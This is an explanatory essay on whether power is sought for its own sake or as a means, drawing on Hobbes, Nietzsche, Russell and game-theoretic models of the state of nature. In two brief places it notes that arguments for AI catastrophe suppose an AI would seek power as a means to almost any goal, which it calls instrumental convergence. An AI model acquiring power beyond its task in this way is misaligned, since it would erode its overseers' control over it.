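# The will to power: power as a basic drive and power as a means

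## What is the difference between wanting power as an end and as a means?

The will to power (in German, *Wille zur Macht*) is the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's (1844–1900) name for a striving for power that he found in living things. On his account, this striving needs no further purpose. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), also described people as restless seekers of power, but he explained the seeking by what power is good for, and most later theorists have followed him. The same conduct often fits both accounts. A ruler may build forts because he loves command or because he fears his neighbours. The accounts differ over what he would do if the neighbours disappeared.

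### Power, ends and means

Power, in the broad sense this dispute requires, is the capacity to achieve one's aims. Strength, money, skill and the keys to a building are all power in this sense. Power over other people is only one form of it, since a hermit who learns to make fire also gains power. Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". He includes natural endowments such as prudence and eloquence, along with riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire and then use to acquire more. He thinks a state has the greatest human power because it combines the powers of many men.

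Hobbes defines power as a means, but his definition does not rule out wanting power as an end, because what a thing is for does not determine why somebody wants it. A postage stamp is by definition a means of paying for the post, yet collectors want stamps that they will never stick on a letter.

An end (also called a final or terminal goal) is something an agent wants for itself and not only for what it leads to. A means, or instrumental goal, is something an agent wants because it helps to reach something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to that bar. If she learned that the bar had closed, she would no longer want to go there but would still want an espresso. Wants can form a chain in this way, each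 depending on an earlier want and a belief. If every want were for the sake of another, the chain would run in a circle or go on forever, so anyone who reasons from goals to actions must have at least one end. This argument doesn't establish what that end is, and power is one of many candidates.

Philosophers usually call the desire for something as an end "intrinsic" or "ultimate". Writers on AI tend to prefer "terminal", which the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* lists as another name for intrinsic value. "Intrinsic" can be misleading when applied to power. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) report in *A Distinction in Value* that several philosophers separate the value a thing has because of its internal properties from the value it has as an end. A person's power depends heavily on locks, laws and rivals, so it is hardly an internal property, but a person can still want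 it for its own sake.

People can also want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would sleep badly otherwise. When theorists call power a means, they normally make the stronger claim that people want it only as a means. A politician who needs office to carry out a reform, but would like to hold it anyway, is a counterexample to that claim.

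People who gain power generally enjoy gaining it, but they may still have wanted it as an end, since the pleasure may be a by-product of getting what they wanted. The psychologists Batson and Shaw (1991) make the same point in *Evidence for Altruism*, where the question is whether anyone ever helps others for the others' sake. They distinguish two claims that are both called hedonism. The strong claim is that pleasure is always the goal of action. The weak claim is only that reaching a goal always brings pleasure, which is compatible with any goal. Only the strong claim would make power a means to pleasure, and it is an empirical claim that may be false.

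### Drives

A drive is a lasting disposition that pushes an agent towards an activity and influences what the agent notices and values. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, reconstructs the concept from Nietzsche's writings with some help from Freud. Many ordinary desires arise on a particular occasion and end with it. A walker passes an ice-cream shop on a hot day, wants an ice cream, eats one and no longer wants one. Drives are more like hunger, which arises even without the sight of food and returns some hours after a meal.

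Drives also affect perception. Katsafanas describes a habitually aggressive man who sees a snub in a cashier's distraction and an attack in another driver's change of lane, so anger seems fitting to him. Katsafanas takes from Freud the distinction between a drive's aim, its characteristic activity, and its object, whatever provides an outlet at the moment. The aim of the man's drive is aggression, and the cashier is just the object available at the time.

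On this model, a person with a drive for power would always aim at power, but the drive's objects, such as an office, a quarrel or a seat on a committee, would change. Being mayor is one way of having power, so his wish to become mayor would not be a wish for a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such wants "realizer" desires. Its example is someone who wants to hold back from yelling at a drunken reveller because he wants to be civil, and holding back is itself a way of being civil.

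A basic drive is a drive that no further motive of the agent explains.

### Two distinctions that look like one

Wanting power as an end or as a means is a matter of why the agent wants it now. This differs from whether the want is basic or derived, which depends on whether another motive explains it. People confuse the two distinctions because they partly overlap. Anyone who wants power merely as a means has a derived want, since their desire for the further goal explains it.

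Some of the things people want as ends may be derived from earlier wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes a theory in which this happens through learning from reward. A young child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence regularly comes before both, so the child comes to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it understands the connection. If the love of power can arise in a similar way, a clerk who once sought promotion to pay the rent might still want authority when he no longer has rent to pay. Evidence that he wants power for its own sake would then not be enough to show that he has a basic drive for it.

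Philosophers disagree about how much such a history matters. Piccinini and Schulz, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, hold that a desire for another person's welfare can be an ultimate desire and still carry a trace of egoism if the agent acquired it because having it brought rewards. They call this "non-classical" altruism. One can ask the same two questions about a desire for power, what it is for and where it came from.

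The opposite mistake is to suppose that any explanation of a want makes it derived. If ancestors who liked being in control left more descendants, natural selection would explain why people like control, but it would not be anyone's motive for wanting it. Sober and Wilson, again as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, make this point about parents. Selection may well have given people an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, and parents with that desire care about their children whatever the effect on their own fitness. A drive for power could likewise have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and still be basic.

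### Three signs

Nobody observes another person's ends directly, but three features of conduct help show whether someone wants power as an end or as a means: whether they stop seeking it once the goal it serves is secure, whether they ever give up power to get something else, and whether they sacrifice more for it than that goal would justify. These features give little help in deciding whether the desire for power is basic or derived, which requires knowing how the desire arose.

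Someone who wants power for the sake of a further goal has no reason to seek more once that goal is secure. Batson and Shaw state the general rule that a motive disappears if the person reaches the ultimate goal by a route that bypasses the intermediate one. Aristotle makes a similar argument about money in the *Politics*. He argues that means have a limit because "the end is always the limit" (IntraText), and in an earlier passage he compares riches to the instruments of an art, which are never unlimited in number or size (reprinted by Classical Wisdom). Fermani (2016) finds two attitudes to wealth in these chapters, one in which practical wisdom directs the desire for wealth to a further end, and one in which the desire is boundless because wealth has become the end.

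This sign is more reliable for showing that someone wants power as a means than that they want it as an end. Someone who permanently stops seeking power probably wanted it for something else. A temporary stop is weaker evidence, because a drive can subside for a while, as hunger does. Someone who never stops may love power for its own sake, or may never feel safe, which is how Hobbes explains much of the striving he describes.

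A minister who uses up her party's goodwill to pass one law is treating goodwill as a means. Someone who builds up influence for decades and never uses it seems more likely to want influence for its own sake, although prudent people keep reserves too. Giving something away doesn't always reduce a person's power. Hobbes observes that riches are power only when their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants, whereas a miser attracts envy and has nobody to defend him. A rich man's gifts may therefore make him more powerful, so they don't show that he wants power only as a means. Better evidence is a person knowingly accepting less power overall for the sake of something else.

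In his chapter on the natural condition of mankind, Hobbes mentions men who enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, and who carry conquest "farther than their security requires". They sacrifice more than safety alone would justify, but that doesn't show that they want power for itself. Batson and Shaw warn, in discussing heroes and martyrs, that some rewards grow with the sacrifice involved, and a hard conquest may bring a glory that an easy one would not. A conqueror may also misjudge how many provinces he needs to be safe. His sacrifice is evidence that he wants power for itself only if it is too great by his own estimate, and too great for every other goal he might plausibly have.

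### Why one case rarely decides

Batson and Shaw compare inferring a motive from a single act to solving "one equation with two unknowns". In their example, music-loving Suzie is unusually attentive one morning to her well-off colleague Frank, who cannot tell whether she wants him or a ticket to the weekend's concert. At lunchtime her father gives her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now be fairly confident that she wanted the ticket, because she passed him over once she could go to the concert without him. The method is to list the goals that might explain the behaviour, then watch what the person does when one of them becomes available without the others. For power, this means letting the person reach the further goal without gaining power, or offering them power that cannot serve that goal, and seeing whether they still seek power.

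Asking people why they want power is a poor way to tell whether they want it as an end or as a means. Batson and Shaw point out that people can be wrong about their own motives, and if Katsafanas is right about drives, they will tend to mistake an end for a means more often than the reverse. An aggressive man can sincerely believe that a cashier provoked him. A man with a drive for power might just as sincerely see threats everywhere and report that he wants power only for protection.

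### A courier and her vans

In an invented example, a courier cares only about delivering one parcel. Delivering it is worth 1 to her, so a 0.80 probability of delivering it is worth 0.80. She has that probability with one van. A second van would raise it to 0.95, a gain of 0.15, at a cost equivalent to 0.05, so she takes it. A third would raise it to 0.97, a gain of only 0.02 for the same cost, so she stops at two.

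A rival in the same position cares about the delivery as much as she does, but he also values control of vans for itself, at 0.06 a van. He buys the second van too, so an observer who saw only that purchase could not tell the two buyers apart. He then buys a third and a fourth, and keeps buying as long as each van is worth more to him than its price of 0.05, even when delivery is practically certain. If his pleasure in new vans fades, he too will stop once the next one is worth less to him than that.

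When each of them owns two vans, another firm might offer certain delivery in exchange for both vans. The courier would accept because her chance of delivery would rise from 0.95 to 1. Her rival would gain the same 0.05 but lose control that he values at 0.12, so he would refuse.

A weaker taste for vans themselves is harder to detect. Suppose a trader values control at only 0.02 a van. The third van is worth 0.04 to him, 0.02 for the delivery and 0.02 for the van itself. At a price of 0.05, he stops buying at the same point as the courier. At 0.03 he buys the third van and she does not, and at 0.01 they both buy it. Endless buying doesn't prove that someone values vans for their own sake either. If the courier had a parcel to deliver every day and thieves took a van every night, she would buy a replacement each morning for as long as she stayed in business.

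Nietzsche holds that living things have a basic drive to seek power for its own sake. Hobbes and most theorists after him explain the pursuit of power by its usefulness for other ends. Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on Hobbes's kind of explanation, in which an AI system would seek power because power would help with almost any goal it might have.

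## How does Hobbes explain the endless pursuit of power without a drive for it?

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes says that everyone has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" until death. He explains that people seek more power because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the power and the means of living well that they already have. Without this explanation, the phrase could describe a drive for power. Hobbes says that the cause is "not always" a hope of greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power, which allows that for some people it is.

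### From one desire to the next

Hobbes's argument starts from his denial that there is a greatest good, of the kind older moral philosophers had described, that would leave a person permanently satisfied. He thinks a person can no more live without desires than without senses, so happiness in this life is a passage from one desired thing to another. On this view, people can still want many things for their own sake, but getting one doesn't stop them from wanting others.

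People also look ahead. Someone who has eaten today expects to be hungry tomorrow, and so wants a full larder as well as a meal. Hobbes says that people want to secure the way to their future desires as well as to enjoy a thing once. Few people know what they will want in ten years, so it makes sense to hold things that help with almost any want, such as money, friends and a good name. The American philosopher John Rawls took a similar view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that a rational person wants "primary goods", including liberties, opportunities and wealth, whatever else he wants.

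The argument so far explains why people would build up a stock of power, but not why they would keep adding to it. One reason is that power can lose its value even if nobody takes it. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man's worth is whatever others would give for the use of his power. An able general is therefore worth more in war than in peace, and a learned and honest judge is worth more in peace. Hobbes also thinks that power grows faster the more of it there is, as a heavy body gathers speed. A reputation for power, for example, attracts people who need protection, and their support adds to that power. So someone who stops acquiring power will fall behind neighbours who don't.

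Those neighbours may also attack. Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, describes life without a government, where the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Kinch Hoekstra explains that differences in strength produce no stable hierarchy on Hobbes's account because the strong remain vulnerable, people who are weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and hardly anyone thinks himself inferior. A man who plants a field and builds a good house can therefore expect others to band together and take his crop, and perhaps his freedom or his life. Whoever takes his place then faces the same danger from the next invader.

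Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable protection is what he calls anticipation: mastering as many other people as possible, by force or trickery, before they become a threat. A person should continue until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him. The pursuit of power therefore has a stopping point in principle, but people are too nearly equal for anyone to reach it in practice. Hobbes writes in *De Cive*, his earlier book on the same subject, that in this condition it would be almost a miracle for even the strongest to die of old age.

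None of these steps requires anyone to like power. Suppose two farmers each feel safe only when they have 10 percent more armed men than the other. They can't both have that, so they take turns hiring until one runs out of money, even though neither has any other use for the men. Like the courier who replaces a stolen van every morning, they keep seeking power for as long as their circumstances make them need it.

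Hobbes says that even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, a new desire follows. Some want fame from new conquests, others want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want admiration for their skill in some art. A king who turns to music once his borders are safe has treated power as a means, though this is less clear of a king who goes on conquering.

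### People who enjoy conquest

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes conquerors who enjoy contemplating their own power and go further than their safety requires. He calls this kind of pleasure glory, and defines it elsewhere in the book as joy from imagining one's own power and ability. Glory is one of his three main causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation, even over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

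Such people may be after the pleasure itself, or the pleasure may only be a by-product of getting the power they want. Hobbes's wording fits both readings. In either case, fear of losing what they have does not explain their conquests, so they are an exception to his main argument.

The exception looks larger in *De Cive*, where Hobbes says that all pleasures of the mind either are glory or lead back to it, and that without fear people would be drawn more greedily to dominion than to society. His reason for the second claim is that dominion is a better way than fellowship to get the benefits of life. People whom nobody threatens would still want power as a means, because servants would be useful to them. Fear is therefore only one of the instrumental reasons for seeking power, though it is the main one in *Leviathan*.

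### Why peaceable neighbours arm

Hobbes thinks many people would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds". They cannot live that way for long if some of their neighbours keep conquering, because a person who only defends himself will eventually face an enemy who has grown too strong. Hobbes concludes that they must also expand to survive, and that others ought to allow it.

Hobbes's explanation works even if few people love conquest, as long as nobody can recognise them. In the preface to *De Cive*, he argues that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, honest people would have to suspect and forestall others because they cannot tell the two apart. As evidence, he points out that countries at peace guard their frontiers, travellers carry swords, and people who live under good laws lock their doors against fellow citizens and their chests against their servants, even if they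 don't think all their servants are thieves.

An invented example shows how this can spread. Two families, the Ashes and the Birches, live on opposite sides of a valley. A raid would cost either family 100, and defences costing 6 would prevent the loss, so defences are worth buying only if the risk of a raid is above 6 percent. The Ashes think there is a 10 percent chance that the Birches are lovers of conquest who will raid them, so they buy guns. The Birches put the chance that the Ashes are such people at only 5 percent, so they would rather keep their money.

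Then the Birches see the Ashes carrying guns home. They assume that lovers of conquest would certainly buy guns and that a peaceable family would do so half the time. Among 1,000 families like the Ashes, the Birches would expect 50 lovers of conquest, all armed, and 950 peaceable families, 475 of them armed. Lovers of conquest would then be 50 of the 525 armed families, or about 9.5 percent. The Birches' expected loss is now 9.5, so they buy guns too. Neither family wants power over the other, and perhaps nobody in the valley wants power over anyone else.

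The Birches' estimate returns to 5 percent if they come to believe that every family buys guns whatever its character, because they can then infer nothing from the Ashes' guns. By then, however, peaceable families are dangerous too, because a frightened family with guns may strike first. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the total risk is 5 percent plus 2 percent of the remaining 95, or 6.9 percent, which is still high enough to justify the guns. Families who bought only walls would not pose this danger to one another, but Hobbes's people do, because anticipation, as he describes it, means attacking first.

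The result also depends on how bad a raid would be. If a raid would cost 1,000, defences costing 6 would be worth buying at any risk above 0.6 percent. Hun Chung reaches a similar conclusion in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), using a game-theoretic model in which people don't know what type of person they face. In his model, universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer peace, and one of the main causes is the value people place on their own lives.

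Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that Chung has to assume either that a substantial share of people love conquest or that people place unlimited value on their own lives. The second assumption doesn't fit Hobbes, who wrote that the pains of life can lead people to count death among the goods. Schaefer and Sohn argue that he doesn't need lovers of conquest. In chapter 13 he derives the need for anticipation before he mentions them, so they worsen a war that would have happened anyway.

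Their model supports this reading. Two people meet, and each either keeps the peace or attacks. They get $2 each if both keep the peace and $1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets $3 and the other gets nothing. People also differ in how much they dislike unequal outcomes. Someone with a "modesty" of α loses α dollars' worth of satisfaction for each dollar of difference. Attacking a peaceful person is worth 3 − 3α and keeping the peace with him is worth 2, so anyone whose α is below one third will attack whatever the other does.

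In one of their examples, α is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. One person in six has an α below one third and will always attack, so the chance of meeting someone peaceful is at most 0.83. People with an α below 0.5 will keep the peace only if that chance is higher, so they attack too, which lowers it to at most 0.625. But even the most modest person, with an α of 1, needs it to be at least two thirds, so everyone attacks. This happens even if nobody has met an attacker, as long as everyone can follow this reasoning and knows that everyone else can.

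Everyone in the example dislikes being ahead of others at least a little. The first to attack want the extra dollar more than they mind the inequality, so the model produces war without anyone who enjoys conquest. It still needs some people who would attack a neighbour they knew to be peaceful, though a tiny share is enough if the rest of the population is spread in the right way. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that a more altruistic population could remain partly peaceful. They also describe an earlier computer simulation by Peter Vanderschraaf in which war occurs only if some people prefer attacking to mutual peace, though a tiny proportion is enough. Neither model shows that war must break out among people who would all keep the peace with a peaceful neighbour. This matters little for Hobbes's account of power, because people who attack for gain also want power as a means.

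### Russell on the love of power

Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power, a new social analysis*, treats the love of power as a motive in its own right. Once people are moderately comfortable, he argues, both individuals and communities pursue power rather than wealth. They may seek wealth to get power, or give up some wealth to get more power, but in both cases their fundamental motive is not economic. He thinks that love of power causes the activities that matter in social affairs, and that nobody can interpret history correctly without realising this. Hobbes, by contrast, thinks people accumulate power so that they can go on living well.

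Russell attributes this restlessness to imagination, which drives people to exert themselves after they have met their primary needs. Hobbes thinks people use imagination mostly to foresee threats to what they have, whereas Russell thinks they can always imagine having more. On Hobbes's main argument, a person who is certain of his next harvest and his neighbours' goodwill therefore has little reason to seek more power, unless it would help him get something else he wants, but Russell would expect him to keep seeking it.

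Russell's observation about wealth doesn't settle whether power is a basic drive, because people can be comfortable without being secure. A rich country with a hostile neighbour may give up much of its wealth for an army, and Hobbes can easily explain this, since his kings are comfortable but afraid. A better test would be whether people who are both comfortable and safe still make sacrifices for power they don't expect to use. Psychologists have run experiments that come closer to such cases than historical examples usually do.

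Russell also offers an ethical test for the love of power: whether the person seeks power for some end beyond power itself. He expects anyone with an active career to come to enjoy power and doesn't ask them to stop, but he asks that they want something else strongly enough to find power unsatisfying unless it serves that purpose. He names Buddha, Christ, Pythagoras and Galileo as the four people who have had the most power. None of them had state support or lived to see his success, and Russell thinks they would have influenced others less if power had been their main aim.

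This test is too easy to pass on its own, because a conqueror who takes a province to make his own country safer is seeking power for an end beyond power. Russell therefore adds a condition about the end. He distinguishes desires for things that everyone can enjoy together from desires for things that only part of society can have, and says that people with power should ultimately aim at cooperation among all mankind rather than the good of one person or group. The conqueror fails this condition if making his country safer harms its neighbours.

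Russell thinks that religion and morality can weaken the desire to be above other people directly, and that changing the political and economic conditions that excite it can do so indirectly. Training also matters, because people become attached to what they are good at, and whether that attachment does harm depends on what they learned. Russell observes that a man who has learned to drop bombs from an aeroplane will prefer that to the dull jobs open to him in peacetime, while a man who has learned to fight yellow fever will prefer that to an army surgeon's work in wartime.

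### What insecurity leaves unexplained

Hobbes explains well why people with different aims compete for the same offices, money and allies, and why people who would prefer peace arm themselves. Little of his reasoning depends on anything specific to humans, and writers on AI use a similar argument, called instrumental convergence. He also gives reasons to expect the pursuit of power to weaken when a government protects its subjects. In chapter 11 he says that people who want ease, fear death and wounds, or love knowledge are disposed to obey a common power. He expects trouble from the poor and hardy who are discontented with their condition, and from men ambitious for military command, who can win military honour only in war.

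Hobbes's account is weaker when someone uses it to explain every conquest after the fact, because a sufficiently fearful ruler could always need more territory. Testing the account requires estimating the ruler's fear from something other than his conquests.

Glory is harder to account for. Part of it may be instrumental, as Schaefer and Sohn point out, because a reputation for avenging insults deters attackers and attracts allies. A man who fights over a smile may be making himself safer, at least when others are watching. But the value of a reputation doesn't explain why anyone would enjoy contemplating his own power when he is alone. Hobbes reports that people do, and uses this in his argument, but he doesn't derive it from insecurity. How much this gap matters depends on how common the pleasure is. Schaefer and Sohn cite the philosopher Gregory Kavka's suggestion that Hobbes may have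 changed his mind about this between *De Cive* and *Leviathan*.

In *Leviathan*, people try to destroy or subdue one another mainly to preserve themselves, and only sometimes for the sake of enjoyment. Hobbes's whole explanation of the pursuit of power as a result of insecurity relies on this ranking. Nietzsche rejected the ranking, since he did not think that living things strive above all to preserve themselves.

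## What did Nietzsche claim about power and life?

Nietzsche claimed that living things strive above all to use and extend their power, and that survival is a usual result of this striving, not its purpose. This reverses Hobbes's view, which ranked survival above power. Nietzsche developed the idea in short passages scattered across most of the books he wrote between 1881 and 1888. He first wrote about the human feeling of power and later, in some passages, extended the idea to every event in the world.

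### From the feeling of power to the will to power

In *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche suggests that human beings lived in fear and helplessness for so long that they became as sensitive as a goldsmith's scales to any change in how powerful they felt, and that seeking the feeling of power became their strongest inclination. He later calls the love of power a demon. He writes that people who have health, food, a home and entertainment stay unhappy while the demon is waiting, and that people who have lost all of these are almost happy once they satisfy it. In 1938, Russell made a similar point about comfortable people. But if the love of power grew out of fear, it may not be a basic drive, even in people who now want power for itself.

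In section 13 of *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche argues that we help and hurt others to exercise power over them. We hurt those who don't yet feel our power, because people in pain ask where the pain came from, while people enjoying themselves seldom look for a cause. We help those who already depend on us, because making them stronger makes us stronger. Even martyrs who die for their church, he says, do it to preserve their feeling of power.

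The phrase "will to power" first appeared in print in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in 1883. In the chapter "On Self-Overcoming", the prophet Zarathustra says he found will to power wherever he found living things. He says he found it even in servants, who obey the strong so that they can rule those weaker still, and that the greatest risk their lives for more power.

Nietzsche continued to write about all life in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). In section 13 he argues against treating self-preservation as an organism's chief instinct, because a living thing "seeks above all to discharge its strength". In section 259 he says that even a healthy aristocracy whose members treat one another as equals will try to grow and to dominate other groups, because that is what living things do. In section 36 he goes further and asks whether the whole world might be will to power.

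A year later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, Nietzsche applied the will to power to history. He argues in section 12 of the second essay that we can learn little about the origin of an organ or a custom from its present use, because stronger powers keep taking things over and giving them new purposes. His main example is punishment. He presents this argument as part of a theory that a will to power operates in all events. In section 7 of the third essay, he says that every animal seeks the conditions in which it can release its strength and reach its greatest feeling of power. He thinks philosophers avoid marriage because a household would get in the way of their strongest activity.

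Nietzsche begins *The Antichrist*, which he wrote in 1888, by defining the good as whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself. He defines happiness as the feeling that power is growing and that one is overcoming a resistance.

### The theories he opposed

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), whose philosophy interested Nietzsche from his student days, taught that the inner nature of everything is a blind will. In living things it appears as a will to life, a striving to survive and reproduce that no satisfaction can end. Schopenhauer concluded that people would do best to deny it. Nietzsche's Zarathustra objects that what doesn't exist can't will anything, while what exists already has what a will to existence would want. The argument is poor because people can want to keep what they have.

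Nietzsche makes a better objection to Schopenhauer in section 19 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. He says that willing is a complicated mixture of sensations, thought and the feeling of giving a command, and that it looks like one thing only because we have one word for it. In his view, Schopenhauer took over a popular prejudice about the will and exaggerated it. The same objection is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the world by a will to power.

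Bernard Reginster reads the will to power mainly as an answer to Schopenhauer's pessimism, according to Lanier Anderson's *Friedrich Nietzsche* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If living things want to overcome resistance, they need obstacles, so hardship is no longer simply a reason to think life bad.

Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) held that each thing strives to persevere in its being. Nietzsche calls the instinct of self-preservation a superfluous teleological principle, an unnecessary appeal to purposes in nature. He blames it on Spinoza's inconsistency, since Spinoza denied that nature acts for purposes. The two philosophers are closer than this criticism suggests, because Spinoza also thought that the mind strives to imagine whatever increases the body's power of acting.

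Nietzsche took Charles Darwin's "struggle for existence" to mean that animals compete mainly to stay alive in conditions of scarcity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* reports that he learned most of what he knew about Darwinism from its German reception, which did not always represent Darwin faithfully. Darwin used the phrase broadly, to include success in leaving offspring, and his theory doesn't require any animal to aim at survival. Natural selection explains which dispositions become common, and an animal with those dispositions may want only food, mates or rank. Nietzsche therefore treats Darwin's explanation of where motives come from as if it proposed a motive to rival the will to power.

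The remaining rival view is strong hedonism, the view that pleasure is the goal of every action. Nietzsche says in the *Genealogy* that an animal's path to power is in most cases a path to unhappiness. If he is right, pleasure is at most a by-product of gaining power. He makes the contrast less clear by writing so often about the *feeling* of power, which a person might get from wine without gaining any power.

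### Risking life for more power

Nietzsche's most direct argument is that living things often risk their lives for more power, which they would not do if survival were their highest aim. In section 349 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, he says that the basic instinct of life aims to expand power and often sacrifices self-preservation to do so.

A single clear case of sacrifice refutes the claim that everything an animal does is for its own survival. Risk-taking doesn't refute it, because taking a risk can improve the animal's chance of survival. As Hobbes explained, a man may attack a stronger neighbour today because he expects to be safer next year.

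People's willingness to sacrifice their lives doesn't show that their aim is power either. A mother who runs into a burning house wants her child to live, and other people die for revenge, for a lover or for their religion. Nietzsche can try to explain each of these by a desire for power, as he does with the martyr, but this is difficult when death is certain, because a dead martyr has neither power nor the feeling of it. He may prefer dying with that feeling to living without it, but he may equally prefer dying to betraying his God.

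Darwin's theory can explain why some animals risk their lives. Suppose one kind of stag avoids fights, lives for twelve years and fathers two calves, while another fights every autumn, dies at eight and fathers ten. If sons take after their fathers, the fighters will soon outnumber the others, and natural selection will have produced animals that shorten their own lives. We still wouldn't know whether the stags were fighting for rank, for mates or out of rage. To find out, an observer could remove the hinds and see whether the fighting continued, then repeat the test with the hinds present but no chance of rising in rank.

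### Self-preservation as a by-product

In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche argues on grounds of economy that we need not assume a separate instinct of self-preservation if organisms discharge their strength and this usually keeps them alive. A young animal that runs and wrestles because it is full of energy becomes fit enough to escape a predator, although it never had predators in mind.

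The idea that living things seek to discharge their strength fits play and growth, but much of what keeps animals alive involves holding strength back. A hedgehog rolls itself into a ball, a fawn lies still in the grass, and a bear sleeps through the winter. Nietzsche could reply that these animals are saving their strength to discharge it later. But a defender of self-preservation could similarly reply that an animal spends its strength now because doing so may help it live longer. Since both theories can explain both kinds of behaviour, economy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

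Evidence could distinguish the two theories if we first used each to predict how an animal would behave. An animal with surplus energy, no threats and nothing to gain should still exert itself if it aims to discharge its strength, but should rest if it exerts itself only to survive. Animals do play in such conditions, but they may play because they enjoy it or because selection has favoured play as practice. Even a tendency to use up energy would not show that animals seek more power.

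Nietzsche warns against explaining life by purposes, yet he says that a living thing seeks to discharge its strength, which sounds like a purpose. He may have meant that it releases its strength the way a spring uncoils when nothing holds it down. If so, the living thing isn't aiming at anything, and so it doesn't want power as an end.

### A theory for people in distress

Nietzsche also tries to explain why so many thinkers have considered self-preservation fundamental. In section 349 of *The Gay Science* he says that the wish to preserve oneself is a symptom of distress. He thinks Spinoza saw survival as the central concern of life because he was consumptive. Darwinian scientists, he claims, mostly had poor ancestors who knew how hard it was to get by, and their theory smells of crowded English towns. He believes that abundance and waste prevail in nature as a whole and that scarcity is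 the exception.

Nietzsche's remarks about Spinoza's lungs and the scientists' grandparents show at most how these people came to hold their view. They don't show that the view is wrong, since a sick man can be right about what living things want. The same kind of argument could also be used against Nietzsche, who was ill for most of his adult life and had to give up his professorship at 34. A critic could say that his illness was bound to make him dream of overflowing strength.

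Nietzsche's claim about nature doesn't depend on anyone's biography. But Darwin relied on the same abundance that Nietzsche describes. Suppose a pair of cod produces two million eggs in a lifetime and the population stays the same size. On average, only two of those eggs become adults that breed. Nature is extravagant here in just the way Nietzsche says, and this extravagance is why there is competition.

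Nietzsche is right that a theory of motivation ought to cover the healthy and well fed, since someone who studies only starving animals may conclude that animals care only about food. He would predict that safe animals stop worrying about survival and start trying to expand. But other theories also predict that safe animals will pursue goals besides survival. A safe animal may look for mates or explore out of curiosity, and people who no longer have to worry about money may take up gardening.

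### The ascetic's power over himself

Nietzsche thinks that people who fast, keep silence or whip themselves are seeking power, even though they seem to be giving it up. In *Daybreak* he describes a scale of ways to feel superior, with the barbarian who torments others at one end and the ascetic who torments himself at the other. The ascetic both commands and suffers, so he can enjoy a victory without an opponent. In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche says that ascetic priests want to be masters of life itself, and that they gain influence over the sick by telling them their suffering is their own fault.

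Anderson observes that ordinary hedonism seems unable to make sense of ascetic self-denial, so it counts in Nietzsche's favour that he has an explanation. But there are other explanations. A hermit may fast because he expects a reward in heaven, because he feels guilty, or because hunger distracts him from a worse pain. Nietzsche himself gives two more in the third essay of the *Genealogy*. He says that the ascetic ideal comes from the instinct of a declining life to protect and preserve itself and, at the end of the essay, that people accepted the ideal because it gave their suffering a meaning. He may have thought of these as different sides of a will to power, but he doesn't show that a need for meaning is a need for power.

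We can investigate the hermit's motive in the same way as that of Suzie, who wanted a concert ticket. If he fasts to get to heaven, and comes to believe that a comfortable life of almsgiving would get him there just as surely, we would expect him to start eating. If he wants mastery over himself, we would expect him to go on fasting, and to look for something harder once fasting becomes easy. Some ascetics would probably stop fasting and others would not.

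Such a test is possible only if some answers could count against the theory. Nietzsche has already explained commanding and obeying, helping and hurting, and even starving by the same motive. If he also says that the hermit who starts eating again has found a subtler form of power, no behaviour could be a counterexample. The claim "he is doing this for power" can be informative when applied to a particular person with particular alternatives, because it can then be false. As a formula for everything that anyone does, it can't explain why a man fasts rather than eats, because it fits both equally well.

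Nietzsche also looked for the will to power in very simple organisms. In a notebook entry quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that protoplasm extends its pseudopodia (the temporary projections an amoeba uses to move and feed) in search of something that resists it. A search for food would produce the same movements. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to find out whether the amoeba prefers what feeds it or what resists it.

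### The notebooks

Many of Nietzsche's strongest statements about power come from notes he didn't publish. In the *Genealogy* he told readers he was preparing a book called *The Will to Power*. By the end of August 1888 he had replaced this plan with one for an *Attempt at a Revaluation of All Values*, and he used some of the drafts in *Twilight of the Idols* and *The Antichrist*. He collapsed in Turin in January 1889 and never wrote philosophy again.

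His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, took control of his papers. She and his friend Heinrich Köselitz published a selection of his notes under the abandoned title, with 483 sections in the 1901 edition and 1,067 in the 1906 edition. They followed one of Nietzsche's outlines but chose the order of the notes, and Förster-Nietzsche presented the result as essentially the great work her brother had meant to write. In the 1960s, the Italian scholars Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari went back to the manuscripts and began an edition with the notes in chronological order. Montinari found that the earlier editors had also cut up some notes and joined others without telling the reader.

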